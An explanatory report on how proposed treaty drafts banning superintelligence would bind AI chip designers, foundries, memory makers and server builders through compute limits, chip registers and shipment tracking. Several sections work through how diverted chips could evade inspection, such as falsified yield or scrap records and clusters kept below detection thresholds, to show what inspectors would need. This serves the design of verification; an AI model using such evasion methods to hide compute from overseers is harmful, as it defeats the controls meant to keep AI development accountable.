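# What a superintelligence ban would require of AI chip companies

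## What are the proposed rules, and which chip companies would they reach?

A superintelligence ban is an agreement among governments to forbid building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for one in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their argument that, by default, whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it. They expect human extinction to follow, so they want every country to stop, perhaps for decades, until someone works out how to build such a system safely.

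Two texts put that demand into treaty language. Yudkowsky and Soares posted *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website in September 2025, with help from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In November 2025, four members of that team released a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the articles, rewrites the governance provisions and adds long notes on feasibility. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published it in its conference proceedings in July 2026. Both groups treat their numbers as guesses that need further study, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

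Both drafts focus on hardware because, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while the supply chain for the hardware that trains AI has a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips (processors built mainly for AI computation), TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC needs machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells. An AI treaty would therefore heavily affect a small number of chip companies, several of which have never built an AI model.

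### The training limits and the 16-chip line

The two drafts set the same limits on AI training runs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. States that join would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. They would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to the treaty's international monitoring agency, which could watch, pause or refuse them. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Further training of models that already exist when the treaty starts would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

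These ceilings are low. MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first being GPT-4. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the number of training operations and leave a margin. Running a finished model (inference) would stay legal, and the treaty body could exempt training for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so data centres would still need chips. But operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the treaty body could not verify.

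A ceiling on FLOP is hard to enforce without knowing who has the chips, so the rule that matters most to chip companies governs where chips are kept. Both drafts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A *covered cluster* is any set of AI chips, in one place or networked, whose capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Machines in different places count as networked if they work on the same job or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every covered cluster would have to be in a monitored site, a data centre that the state has declared to the treaty body and opened to inspectors. Private owners could keep their chips there and use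 them remotely.

Scher and colleagues base the figure of sixteen chips on how long a small hidden set would need to reach each limit. If sixteen H100s run in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit, and do useful work half the time, each chip averages its 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations a second. Together they deliver 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, they would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days, but would need 731 days, or two years, of uninterrupted running to reach the banned 10^24. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in 1.2 days.

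The 10^23 ceiling on further training of existing models is easier to reach. A group with a legal, unmonitored set of sixteen chips could do so in about 73 days. Scher and colleagues count on preventing modifications this large to models from before the treaty, many of which are free to download.

Cost and ease of detection also influenced the choice of sixteen chips. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which puts the limit well beyond hobbyists, though MIRI notes that this is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Smaller sets of hidden chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything under 100 to be quite difficult. They admit that sixteen will be a challenge and chose it partly because a lower limit would be even harder to police. A footnote to the book's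 draft gives sixteen as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues allow that the limit may have to drop to eight.

The threshold may have to fall further. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year, so the cluster size worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. The drafts would ban research into such algorithms for this reason, but no ban has been in force since they appeared. On that trend, a threshold as strict as sixteen was in 2025 would be about five in late 2026. Under both drafts, the head of the treaty body could lower the threshold immediately for thirty days, and for longer with the council's consent. A product that a chipmaker sold freely one month could then require a monitored site the next.

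Even a limit of sixteen H100s would cover some products and not others. Two of Nvidia's standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit and so are not covered, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rules. Nvidia describes its Blackwell design, launched in 2024, as a single system joining 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI runs on), so one unit exceeds the limit as sold. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a group of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips also exceed it. Read literally, the rules would make a chipmaker's own warehouse a covered cluster once it held more than sixteen finished H100s, because chips in the same place count even if they are not plugged in.

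It is unclear how the rules would treat ordinary graphics cards. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so about 50 to 160 gaming computers in one room would match the limit. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and both drafts leave the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written. The wording of that annex would matter a great deal to Nvidia and AMD, which sell both kinds of chip.

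### How an AI chip gets made, and by whom

The drafts would place monitors along the whole route from factory to data centre, so they would reach companies at each stage of manufacture.

AI chip production starts with design. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip output, names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on its TPU chips, and Marvell and Alchip as firms that support Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip arm. Huawei designs AI chips in China, and the start-ups Cerebras and Groq also design their own. Most of these companies depend on specialised design software, and MacroPolo lists Cadence and Synopsys as its main suppliers. Nvidia and AMD don't own factories for their AI chips, so they send finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others.

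The foundry prints the design onto a silicon wafer in layers by shining light through patterned masks. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light from machines made by ASML. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, describe each machine as the size of a school bus. Each one weighs about 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The foundry then cuts the wafer into logic dies, the main processors of the finished chips. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, but Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC also run advanced factories.

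Meanwhile, in other factories, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data quickly. Without HBM, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

Packaging joins the logic die and the HBM stacks. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research newsletter, TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process starts with an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between the dies. Both go onto it side by side, and the whole assembly then goes onto a substrate, a base that connects it to a circuit board. The AI chip is complete only after this step. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are other large packaging firms.

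Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. An inspector on a CoWoS line would therefore see almost entirely AI chips. An inspector checking TSMC's advanced wafers would mostly see other customers' products, such as phone processors, and would need to pick out the AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable, because AI chips have distinctively large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

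In the last stages of production, test engineers check each chip on machines from suppliers such as Advantest and Teradyne, and firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn mount the chips on boards, according to LeanSupplAI, a supply-chain vendor. Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo sell servers to the companies that will run them. To find chips already in use, investigators would want past sales records from firms including these four and the chip designers, according to Scher and colleagues.

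They also add up the staff of TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SMIC, Nvidia, AMD, Huawei, ASML, SK Hynix and Micron and get 896,000 people, of whom only a few thousand may be crucial researchers. They suggest that if governments wanted to monitor chip research, it might be cheaper to monitor the companies than the individuals.

### The duties that follow for each kind of company

Both drafts place every obligation on "each Party", meaning a state, and neither lists separate duties for chipmakers. A state promises that no covered cluster on its territory will exist outside monitored sites, or that no one under its jurisdiction will conduct prohibited research, and it must then bind its companies through its own law. The United States did this for chemical firms with a 1998 act, after it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The duties of Nvidia or ASML therefore have to be inferred from what the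 articles on states would require each government to demand.

The article on chip production (Article VI in both texts) has the widest reach. Monitoring would cover the fabrication of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then packaging, testing and assembly, until the finished chips are in a declared site. If the treaty body cannot monitor a factory, the factory must stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible. A government that was slow to admit inspectors would therefore halt its own country's AI chip production.

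AI chips moving between Parties would have a presumption of approval, and sales to states outside the treaty a presumption of denial. Manufacturing equipment would get no presumption of approval even between Parties. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for a few years, but a factory can turn out chips for many more, and a state might join, build up its factories and then leave. The equipment rules would cover tools for depositing, etching, measuring, testing and packaging, as well as ASML's scanners. Sales of ordinary chips to buyers outside the treaty would also need authorisation if the chips were from the 28-nanometre generation onwards, which is far older than the processes used to make AI chips.

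| Kind of company | Examples | What its government would have to require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei | Open past sales records; add on-chip controls if the treaty body calls for them; drop work on faster or more efficient AI chips unless the treaty body allows it |
| Foundries | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Admit monitors wherever AI logic dies are in production, or halt that production; limit research into better AI-chip processes |
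| Memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Accept the same monitoring and research limits for HBM |
| Packagers and testers | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Account for every AI chip finished, and keep broken ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction |
| Toolmakers | ASML, Advantest, Teradyne | Sell equipment for making AI chips only with case-by-case approval, even to buyers in member states |
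| Server builders | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo | Open past sales records; ship systems above the 16-chip line only to monitored sites, after 14 days' notice |

TSMC would have the most to monitor, but Taiwan might not be able to join the proposed treaty. Although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty either, it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits international inspectors to its nuclear plants through a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues propose the same kind of arrangement for the new treaty.

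### Where the two drafts differ

The two proposals differ most over who decides. The book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which decides mostly by majority vote. Scher and colleagues replace this with a council of the United States and China, which acts only by consensus and can admit other countries later. A Coalition Technical Body works under the council, and either country can veto its decisions.

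The November text is much stricter for ASML than the book's draft. It requires the council's consensus for any sale of chipmaking equipment between member states, so Washington and Beijing could each veto a Dutch company's shipment to South Korea, for example. The book's draft calls only for an assessment of whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. The proposed rules for chip deliveries also became stricter. The September version required only that the agency have the chance to observe a transfer, while the November text requires the technical body to approve it first.

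Three provisions appear only in the November text. One lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no state can build up enough capacity to race ahead after withdrawing. Another lets the council remotely disable chips whose use it cannot verify. Both drafts list on-chip mechanisms among the methods that monitors may use, but only Scher and colleagues include "remote deactivation capabilities". Since the council acts by consensus, neither the United States nor China could switch off the other's chips without the other's agreement. Together they could switch off anyone else's, and a buyer in France or the Gulf would have to consider that before ordering.

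The remaining addition is a memory test for clusters. The November text also covers any set of chips whose combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total on sixteen H100s, regardless of the set's speed. Scher and colleagues want to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run across many small sets, each under the limit. A chip with the H100's speed and twice its memory would cross the line at nine units instead of seventeen, so adding memory to make a chip more useful to customers would also bring smaller sets of it under control.

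Both drafts would allow AI chip production to continue as long as monitors can track the chips, so that the world keeps their benefits. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues say governments could ban new AI chips altogether if monitoring the factories and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online supplement that stopping the production of new AI chips "would be simple", given how few suppliers there are.

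## How would every new AI chip be counted and registered?

Article VI of both drafts would have monitors follow every AI chip from the fabrication of its logic die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the finished chip is at a declared site. In an earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think governments would have to treat AI chips almost as seriously as nuclear materials and track them from the factory for the rest of their lives. MIRI recommends following chips rather than data centres because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

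Scher and colleagues think only two or three TSMC plants can run the five-nanometre process behind most AI chips, so there would be few places to watch. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect tracking chips from fabrication to be technically sufficient today, since governments could halt production at those plants if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risks, and their assessment does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty issues.

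*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), gives "high" readiness ratings to tracking shipments through manufacturers and confirming that a factory has shut down. It rates inspecting a working factory only "medium", which means that real-world use would take significant effort. So it is easier to check that a factory makes nothing than to check that it makes the number of chips it declares.

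### What inspectors would count

Both drafts leave the exact list of monitored steps and the methods to unwritten annexes, so the counts below are inferred from how factories make the chips.

| Step | What inspectors would count | What the company would have to record and open |
|---|---|---|
| HBM production (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Finished memory stacks | Stacks made, rejected and shipped, with the buyer of each batch |
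| Logic fabrication (mainly TSMC) | Wafers started and finished for each AI design | Which design each wafer carries, and each wafer's number |
| Wafer testing and cutting | Dies that pass and dies that fail | Test results by wafer and position; the failed dies themselves |
| Packaging (TSMC, ASE, Amkor) | Dies and HBM stacks going in, packages coming out | Failed packages, and stocks waiting on the line |
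| Final testing | Working chips, each with a serial number | The link between each serial number and its die |
| Board and server assembly (Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn) | Chips received, mounted and returned | The server that holds each chip, and its buyer |

Chip companies already keep much of the information a registry would need. Their factories number wafers and log each one's progress so that engineers can trace defects. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip-equipment trade association SEMI, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to finished device. Cryptographic signatures would tie together the design files, the factory data and the silicon, and independent auditors would check them. Treaty inspectors would have a harder job than a customer's auditors, because the company or its government may want to deceive them. They would have to count some wafers, dies and packages themselves.

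Each chip would ultimately enter a register. Under Article V, every state would give the treaty body a list of its covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The list would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their connections, and their serial numbers "where available". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is more demanding and expects an international body to run a database of all powerful AI chips.

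Under Article VI of the drafts, monitors track every new AI chip until it is in a declared site, but Article V allows sets of up to sixteen H100-equivalents to stay outside such sites. Neither article specifies when monitors may stop tracking, for example, eight new chips bought by a university. Scher and colleagues ask states only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside clusters, and decided against requiring a register of all such chips. They expect few chips to be unaccounted for once states have listed their clusters.

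### A material balance for one chip

The material balance that nuclear inspectors use to check a plant also works for chips. What went into the plant must equal what came out plus what is still inside.

Nvidia's H200 makes a simple example. Nvidia still had about 700,000 of them in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, a single logic die with a published area of 814 square millimetres, and six HBM stacks beside it. Foundries print these dies on round wafers 300 millimetres across. A standard formula estimates how many fit, where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die:

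dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

The wafer's area divided by the die's area is 86.8. The subtraction removes 23.4 for incomplete dies around the edge, so each wafer has about 63 whole ones. Some of those have defects, and the share that work is the yield. The balance is then:

wafers × dies per wafer × yield = finished chips + chips scrapped in packaging + change in stock

Foundries keep their yields secret, so this example assumes that 70 percent of dies work and that packaging ruins 2 percent of those. A batch of 1,000 wafers then has 63,000 dies, of which 44,100 work. Packaging them produces 43,218 finished chips and 882 failures. Inspectors can check this count against high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since 44,100 packages use 264,600 stacks. The memory makers' shipments should match that number after adjusting for inventory. Epoch AI notes that a failed packaging attempt can ruin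 both the die and its memory, so 5,292 of those stacks would be in the scrap.

Someone who wanted to steal 630 chips from this batch, or 1 percent of the dies, could record working dies as defective or finished chips as packaging failures.

| For 1,000 wafers | Honest books | Stolen dies recorded as defective | Stolen chips recorded as packaging failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies declared working | 44,100 | 43,470 | 44,100 |
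| Declared yield | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Packages declared failed | 882 | 869 | 1,512 |
| Finished chips declared | 43,218 | 42,601 | 42,588 |
| HBM stacks declared used | 264,600 | 260,820 | 264,600 |

Counting HBM stacks helps against someone who steals dies. The 630 dies need 3,780 memory stacks to become useful chips, and if the memory makers' records are accurate, no one outside the system can buy those stacks. But the count does nothing against someone who steals finished chips, because each one leaves with its memory attached. The die and stack counts still match, and the only sign of trouble is a packaging loss of 3.4 percent instead of 2, which ordinary variation between batches could explain.

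So the inspectors would have to look at the scrap. If 630 of the 1,512 packages declared as failures are missing, an inspector who asks for ten at random has a better than 99 percent chance of finding a gap. Stolen dies are harder to catch because they are only 630 of the 19,530 declared defective, so inspectors would need a random sample of about 92 for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. These are small samples for a factory that handles thousands of wafers a day. The checks work only if the factory keeps all its scrap and inspectors can tell which wafer, and which position on it, each piece came from. Otherwise the thief could fill the gaps with real rejects from another batch.

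The drafts would make companies keep broken chips for certified destruction and forbid salvaging their parts without permission. But that rule covers "AI chips", which may not include a bare die that fails its test before packaging. The annex would need to include such dies explicitly. Designers also sell some dies with their faulty sections switched off, so a die that a factory honestly rejects for one product could still be usable in another.

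Partly finished chips make the count harder. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the chip is sold (with a range of eight to fourteen), and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. At the beginning of 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at cost, including $8.8 billion of partly finished work. Epoch AI guesses that 70 percent of the partly finished chips had reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. Inspectors would have to count these stocks physically at the start and end of each period, as nuclear inspectors do, or a thief could pass off missing chips as still in production.

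Nobody outside the factory can draw up this balance accurately enough for a treaty. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's wafer output by dividing its revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For three-nanometre wafers in 2025, Epoch's figures are between 4 and 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and analysts' estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. Memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately.

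### What a one percent error would cost

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that American companies' AI chip production will total about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, faster than the H100. The American companies design the chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited the estimate in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June.

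One percent of that output is about 69,000 chips. Using the assumptions behind the sixteen-chip line, Scher and colleagues calculate that a single H100 would need 11,691 days to perform the banned 10^24 operations. If each missing chip were only as fast as an H100, 69,000 of them would need about four hours. A B300 is faster, so the real time would be shorter.

A thief would struggle to run all 69,000 chips at one site without being detected. At 700 watts per H100, they would draw about 48 megawatts before cooling, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. It would be safer to spread the chips across 69 sites of 1,000 each, all well below that limit. Any one of those sites could reach 10^24 operations in under twelve days.

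A factory could hide the same one percent by slightly understating its yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million three- and five-nanometre wafers in 2025, and that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 460,000 of them, or 12 percent. If those wafers all held dies the size of the H200's, understating the yield by one percentage point would hide about 290,000 working dies. A newer Nvidia chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 145,000 chips, if the thief could also get the memory.

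Sixteen chips, the most that anyone would be allowed to keep unmonitored, are about two in every million of a year's output. Comparing totals can show that a factory's records are roughly correct, but it can't be accurate enough to reveal sixteen missing chips. To notice those, inspectors would need a serial number for each chip and someone who expects it to arrive.

### Does a factory know what it is making?

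The balance starts with a count of wafers that carry AI designs, so it fails if the factory's list of those designs is wrong, as has already happened at TSMC.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American export controls. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, one of China's main AI chips. TSMC told the US government, and Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. In March 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million of these dies.

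TSMC's material balance could have been perfect throughout, with every die delivered to the customer who ordered it and all scrap accounted for. TSMC supplied only the logic dies, so it never saw the HBM that would have identified them as parts of an AI chip. An inspector at the foundry wouldn't see it either, and would have to rely on the die's matrix-multiplying circuits and the customer's word. This is a good reason for Article VI to start at fabrication, even though Epoch AI's figures suggest that packaging lines are the easiest place to count.

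The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to foundries and to the outside firms that package and test chips. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the rule presumes that any advanced logic chip these companies want to export is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and the company must show otherwise or get a licence.

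There are three ways to overcome the presumption. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a chip's designer can apply to the bureau for approval, and a government committee reviews its record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of computing power, and its ties to other companies. In the meantime, designers that meet certain criteria count as "authorised", though sales involving them require extra checks and quarterly reports. In the other two ways, either the foundry itself or a packaging company approved by the bureau certifies that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A phone processor has about 20 billion and an H100 has 80 billion, so the test separates most phone chips from most AI chips without anyone having to know what the customer plans to do.

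The rule was still in its transition period in late 2026. Authorised status was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for applications to 31 December. After that, a designer who has applied can keep the status for 180 days. Feith suspects that a separate loophole may let Chinese companies order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung, and he wants the government to close it urgently if it exists.

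A treaty body could adopt the presumption and treat every large advanced die as an AI chip until someone shows otherwise. That would help most with designs from unfamiliar customers. It would also subject many chips not meant for AI to inspection, because about 88 percent of advanced wafers in 2025 went to buyers other than the four big AI designers. Counting the transistors on each die is less useful when a customer splits one large processor into several small dies and joins them elsewhere, so the American rule requires the packager to count the transistors in the finished product.

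Inspectors would also want to verify that a chip matches its design, particularly if the treaty relies on controls inside it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, examine how an attacker could tamper with a chip at any point from design to manufacture, and find that no single existing countermeasure protects sufficiently against these attacks. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where tampering would do the most harm. Because the industry is so opaque, they also want neutral third parties to do the verifying, and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. Barnett and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking that new chips contain the required controls. They give this their lowest grade, which means that not even a working prototype exists.

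A factory usually knows the physical facts about its chips, such as die size and transistor count, but it has to trust the customer about what a chip is for and who will end up with it. The American rule reduces this reliance on trust, but a government still has to decide which designers are honest.

### Missile plants and plutonium as models

Scher and colleagues point to two inspection systems as precedents. One is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at certain former missile plants. American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one at Magna, in Utah. They watched the gates around the clock and could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The inspectors stayed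 outside the plants, so the owners kept most of their secrets.

This kind of portal monitoring would appeal to TSMC, which would rather have inspectors at the gate than on the factory floor. But a missile needs a large vehicle, whereas someone could carry an AI chip out in a bag, so the guards would have to search people as well as lorries. Chips would also be harder to tell apart. Votkinsk kept making a permitted missile whose first stage looked like the banned missile's, and inspectors had x-rays to distinguish them, but Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function is hard to judge from its outside. The INF Treaty also banned its missiles outright, so a single one at the gate would have been a violation. A chip factory would send out thousands of legal AI chips a day, and the inspectors would have to notice when the number was slightly wrong.

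The second precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It uses material accounting, backed by seals and cameras. Scher and colleagues cite more than 700 declared facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The agency also advises on the design of new plants to make them easy to inspect, and similar advice could be useful for the chip factories now under construction.

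In some ways, chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is a liquid or powder that inspectors can measure only approximately, while chips are separate objects that can be counted and numbered. There are also far fewer advanced chip factories than nuclear sites.

In other ways, AI chips are harder to track than plutonium. A sensor at a door can detect plutonium's radiation, but an AI chip in a bag looks like any other electronics. A reprocessing plant handles little except nuclear material, while a chip factory may print AI dies and phone processors on the same machines. There is also less time to detect a loss. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state would need some time to make a bomb from it. A thousand stolen chips, once installed, could finish a forbidden training run in twelve days, so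 a monthly count could miss the whole run, though a thief would also need time to build the site.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and designs its checks to detect losses of that size. The drafts propose sixteen chips as the threshold for monitoring, but nobody has set a similar figure for how many missing chips should cause alarm. If that figure were 1,000, inspectors could do much of their work by balancing totals and checking random samples, but if it were sixteen, they would have to track every chip by serial number.

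### Finding the chips already sold

Counting new chips would leave out the millions that companies sold before the treaty, so investigators would look for those in the sales records of chip designers, server builders and distributors. Scher and colleagues want the records to cover the previous few years and identify the buyers, so that authorities can check the sales against the clusters that owners have declared.

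National authorities would get the complete records. International inspectors might check only samples, which would protect some commercial information. Scher and colleagues think the records would help even against secret government projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful for a country searching its own territory for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. They expect authorities to be monitoring the largest clusters on the first day and all clusters above 1,000 within ten days, but to need up to two years for those between 16 and 100. The two-year estimate conflicts with their own Article V, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster.

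A more basic weakness of sales records is that they show only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips, rented them out, or been a front for a smuggler. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's researchers, working from outside, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. The researchers attributed another 1.12 million to China in general and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

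Knowing who owns a chip is also different from knowing where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres holding only about 15 percent of the chips, though it used public sources and was looking for large sites. Companies' private records would fill many of the gaps, because Nvidia knows far more about its customers than an outside researcher can. But those records would not show what happened to a server after a dishonest buyer took delivery.

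Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if monitors could track every new chip from the start of the treaty, they would need to search for hidden chips only once. The more chips leave the factories uncounted before then, the larger that search would be. Barnett and colleagues therefore want international tracking to begin soon. Nvidia and the other designers could start without a treaty by recording serial numbers, buyers and delivery addresses, and by asking buyers to report resales.

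## How would new chips be delivered only to monitored sites?

Articles V and VI of both drafts cover the tracking of chips on their way to data centres, after the factory has given them serial numbers and entered them in its accounts. To carry out these articles, states would need information from sellers, which are often not the companies that designed the chips. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, Nvidia sells its chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' parts and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. A computer maker such as Dell or Supermicro may therefore know a delivery address that Nvidia does not.

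### One shipment, step by step

If a server builder in Mexico sold ten of Nvidia's Blackwell racks to a data centre in France, and both countries had joined the treaty, the racks could go only to a monitored site. Each rack holds 72 chips, which is over the sixteen-chip limit.

The treaty body must receive notice of the shipment at least 14 days before it leaves. The drafts don't list what the notice should contain, but it would be of little use without the serial numbers, the buyer, the route and the address. Mexico's government would have to get these details from the server builder.

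Officials then decide whether to allow the shipment. Both countries are members, so the sale has a presumption of approval, and officials would need a reason to refuse it. The obvious reason would be that the destination is missing from France's register or closed to inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. They would also let the treaty body order a country to move its chips into fewer sites. A buyer in a remote place might have to rent space elsewhere before taking delivery.

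The United States or China could also, in principle, use its veto under the November text to block a sale from Mexico to France for political reasons. Article V of the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only a chance to observe transfers, but Article VI forbids any sale of AI chips that the agency has not authorised. The server builder would therefore need permission under either text.

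Inspectors may watch the racks leave. Mexico and France must then agree with the treaty body on the route, who has custody and how the buyer will confirm receipt. The treaty body may also demand chain-of-custody records, which list everyone who held the goods and when. Freight companies would fill in those records and could falsify them, so inspectors could seal the racks in Mexico and check the seals in France, as nuclear inspectors do with containers.

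An intact seal proves only that nobody opened the rack after the inspector closed it. Someone still has to compare the 720 serial numbers with those in the notice, either before sealing or on arrival. France would then add the chips to its register, which it must update at least every 90 days.

Neither Article V nor Article VI sets a deadline for reporting a shipment that fails to arrive. Reports would need to come within days, because a thousand H100s could finish a banned training run in under twelve days. The 90-day register would be far too slow for detecting a missing shipment.

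Shipments before the racks' final delivery may also need a notice. Article V covers "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international", and a finished chip usually travels from the packaging plant to a board assembler, a server builder and then the customer. If every step counts as a transfer, each chip needs three or more approvals. The waiting periods can overlap, because a company can file notice while the chips are still in production. But if a customer cancels and the seller finds another buyer, the 14 days start again. The only exception is for emergency transfers made for safety or security, which the treaty body can verify afterwards.

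Deliveries to armed forces and intelligence agencies would be the hardest to confirm. Article VII allows sensitive sites to replace some physical access by foreign inspectors with more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept this to make the agreement more palatable, though they warn that different rules for different sites could seem unfair. Outsiders might have their last chance to count these buyers' chips directly when the chips leave the server builder.

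### Returns, repairs and scrap

Both drafts count broken, surplus and retired AI chips as working ones until the treaty body certifies their destruction. Otherwise, an operator could report a working chip as broken and keep it. The ban on salvage also helps keep the memory count accurate, since HBM stacks taken from scrapped chips would be useful to someone with unrecorded logic dies.

Operators send faulty hardware back to the supplier, and each return would be a transfer that needed 14 days' notice, as would each replacement. A failed server is unlikely to qualify as a safety or security emergency, so data centres would probably keep more spares on site, and those would be on the register too.

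The rules would also cover the supplier's repair workshop. Broken chips count the same as working ones, so a workshop with seventeen broken H100s would hold a covered cluster and would have to become a monitored site. Nvidia, AMD and the server makers would have reason to run a few large repair centres instead of many local ones.

A chip is useful for a few years. If production stayed level for longer than that, data centres would retire roughly as many chips each year as companies sold, and inspectors would have to certify the destruction of millions a year. Destroying the chips at the data centre would avoid having to track them on a second journey.

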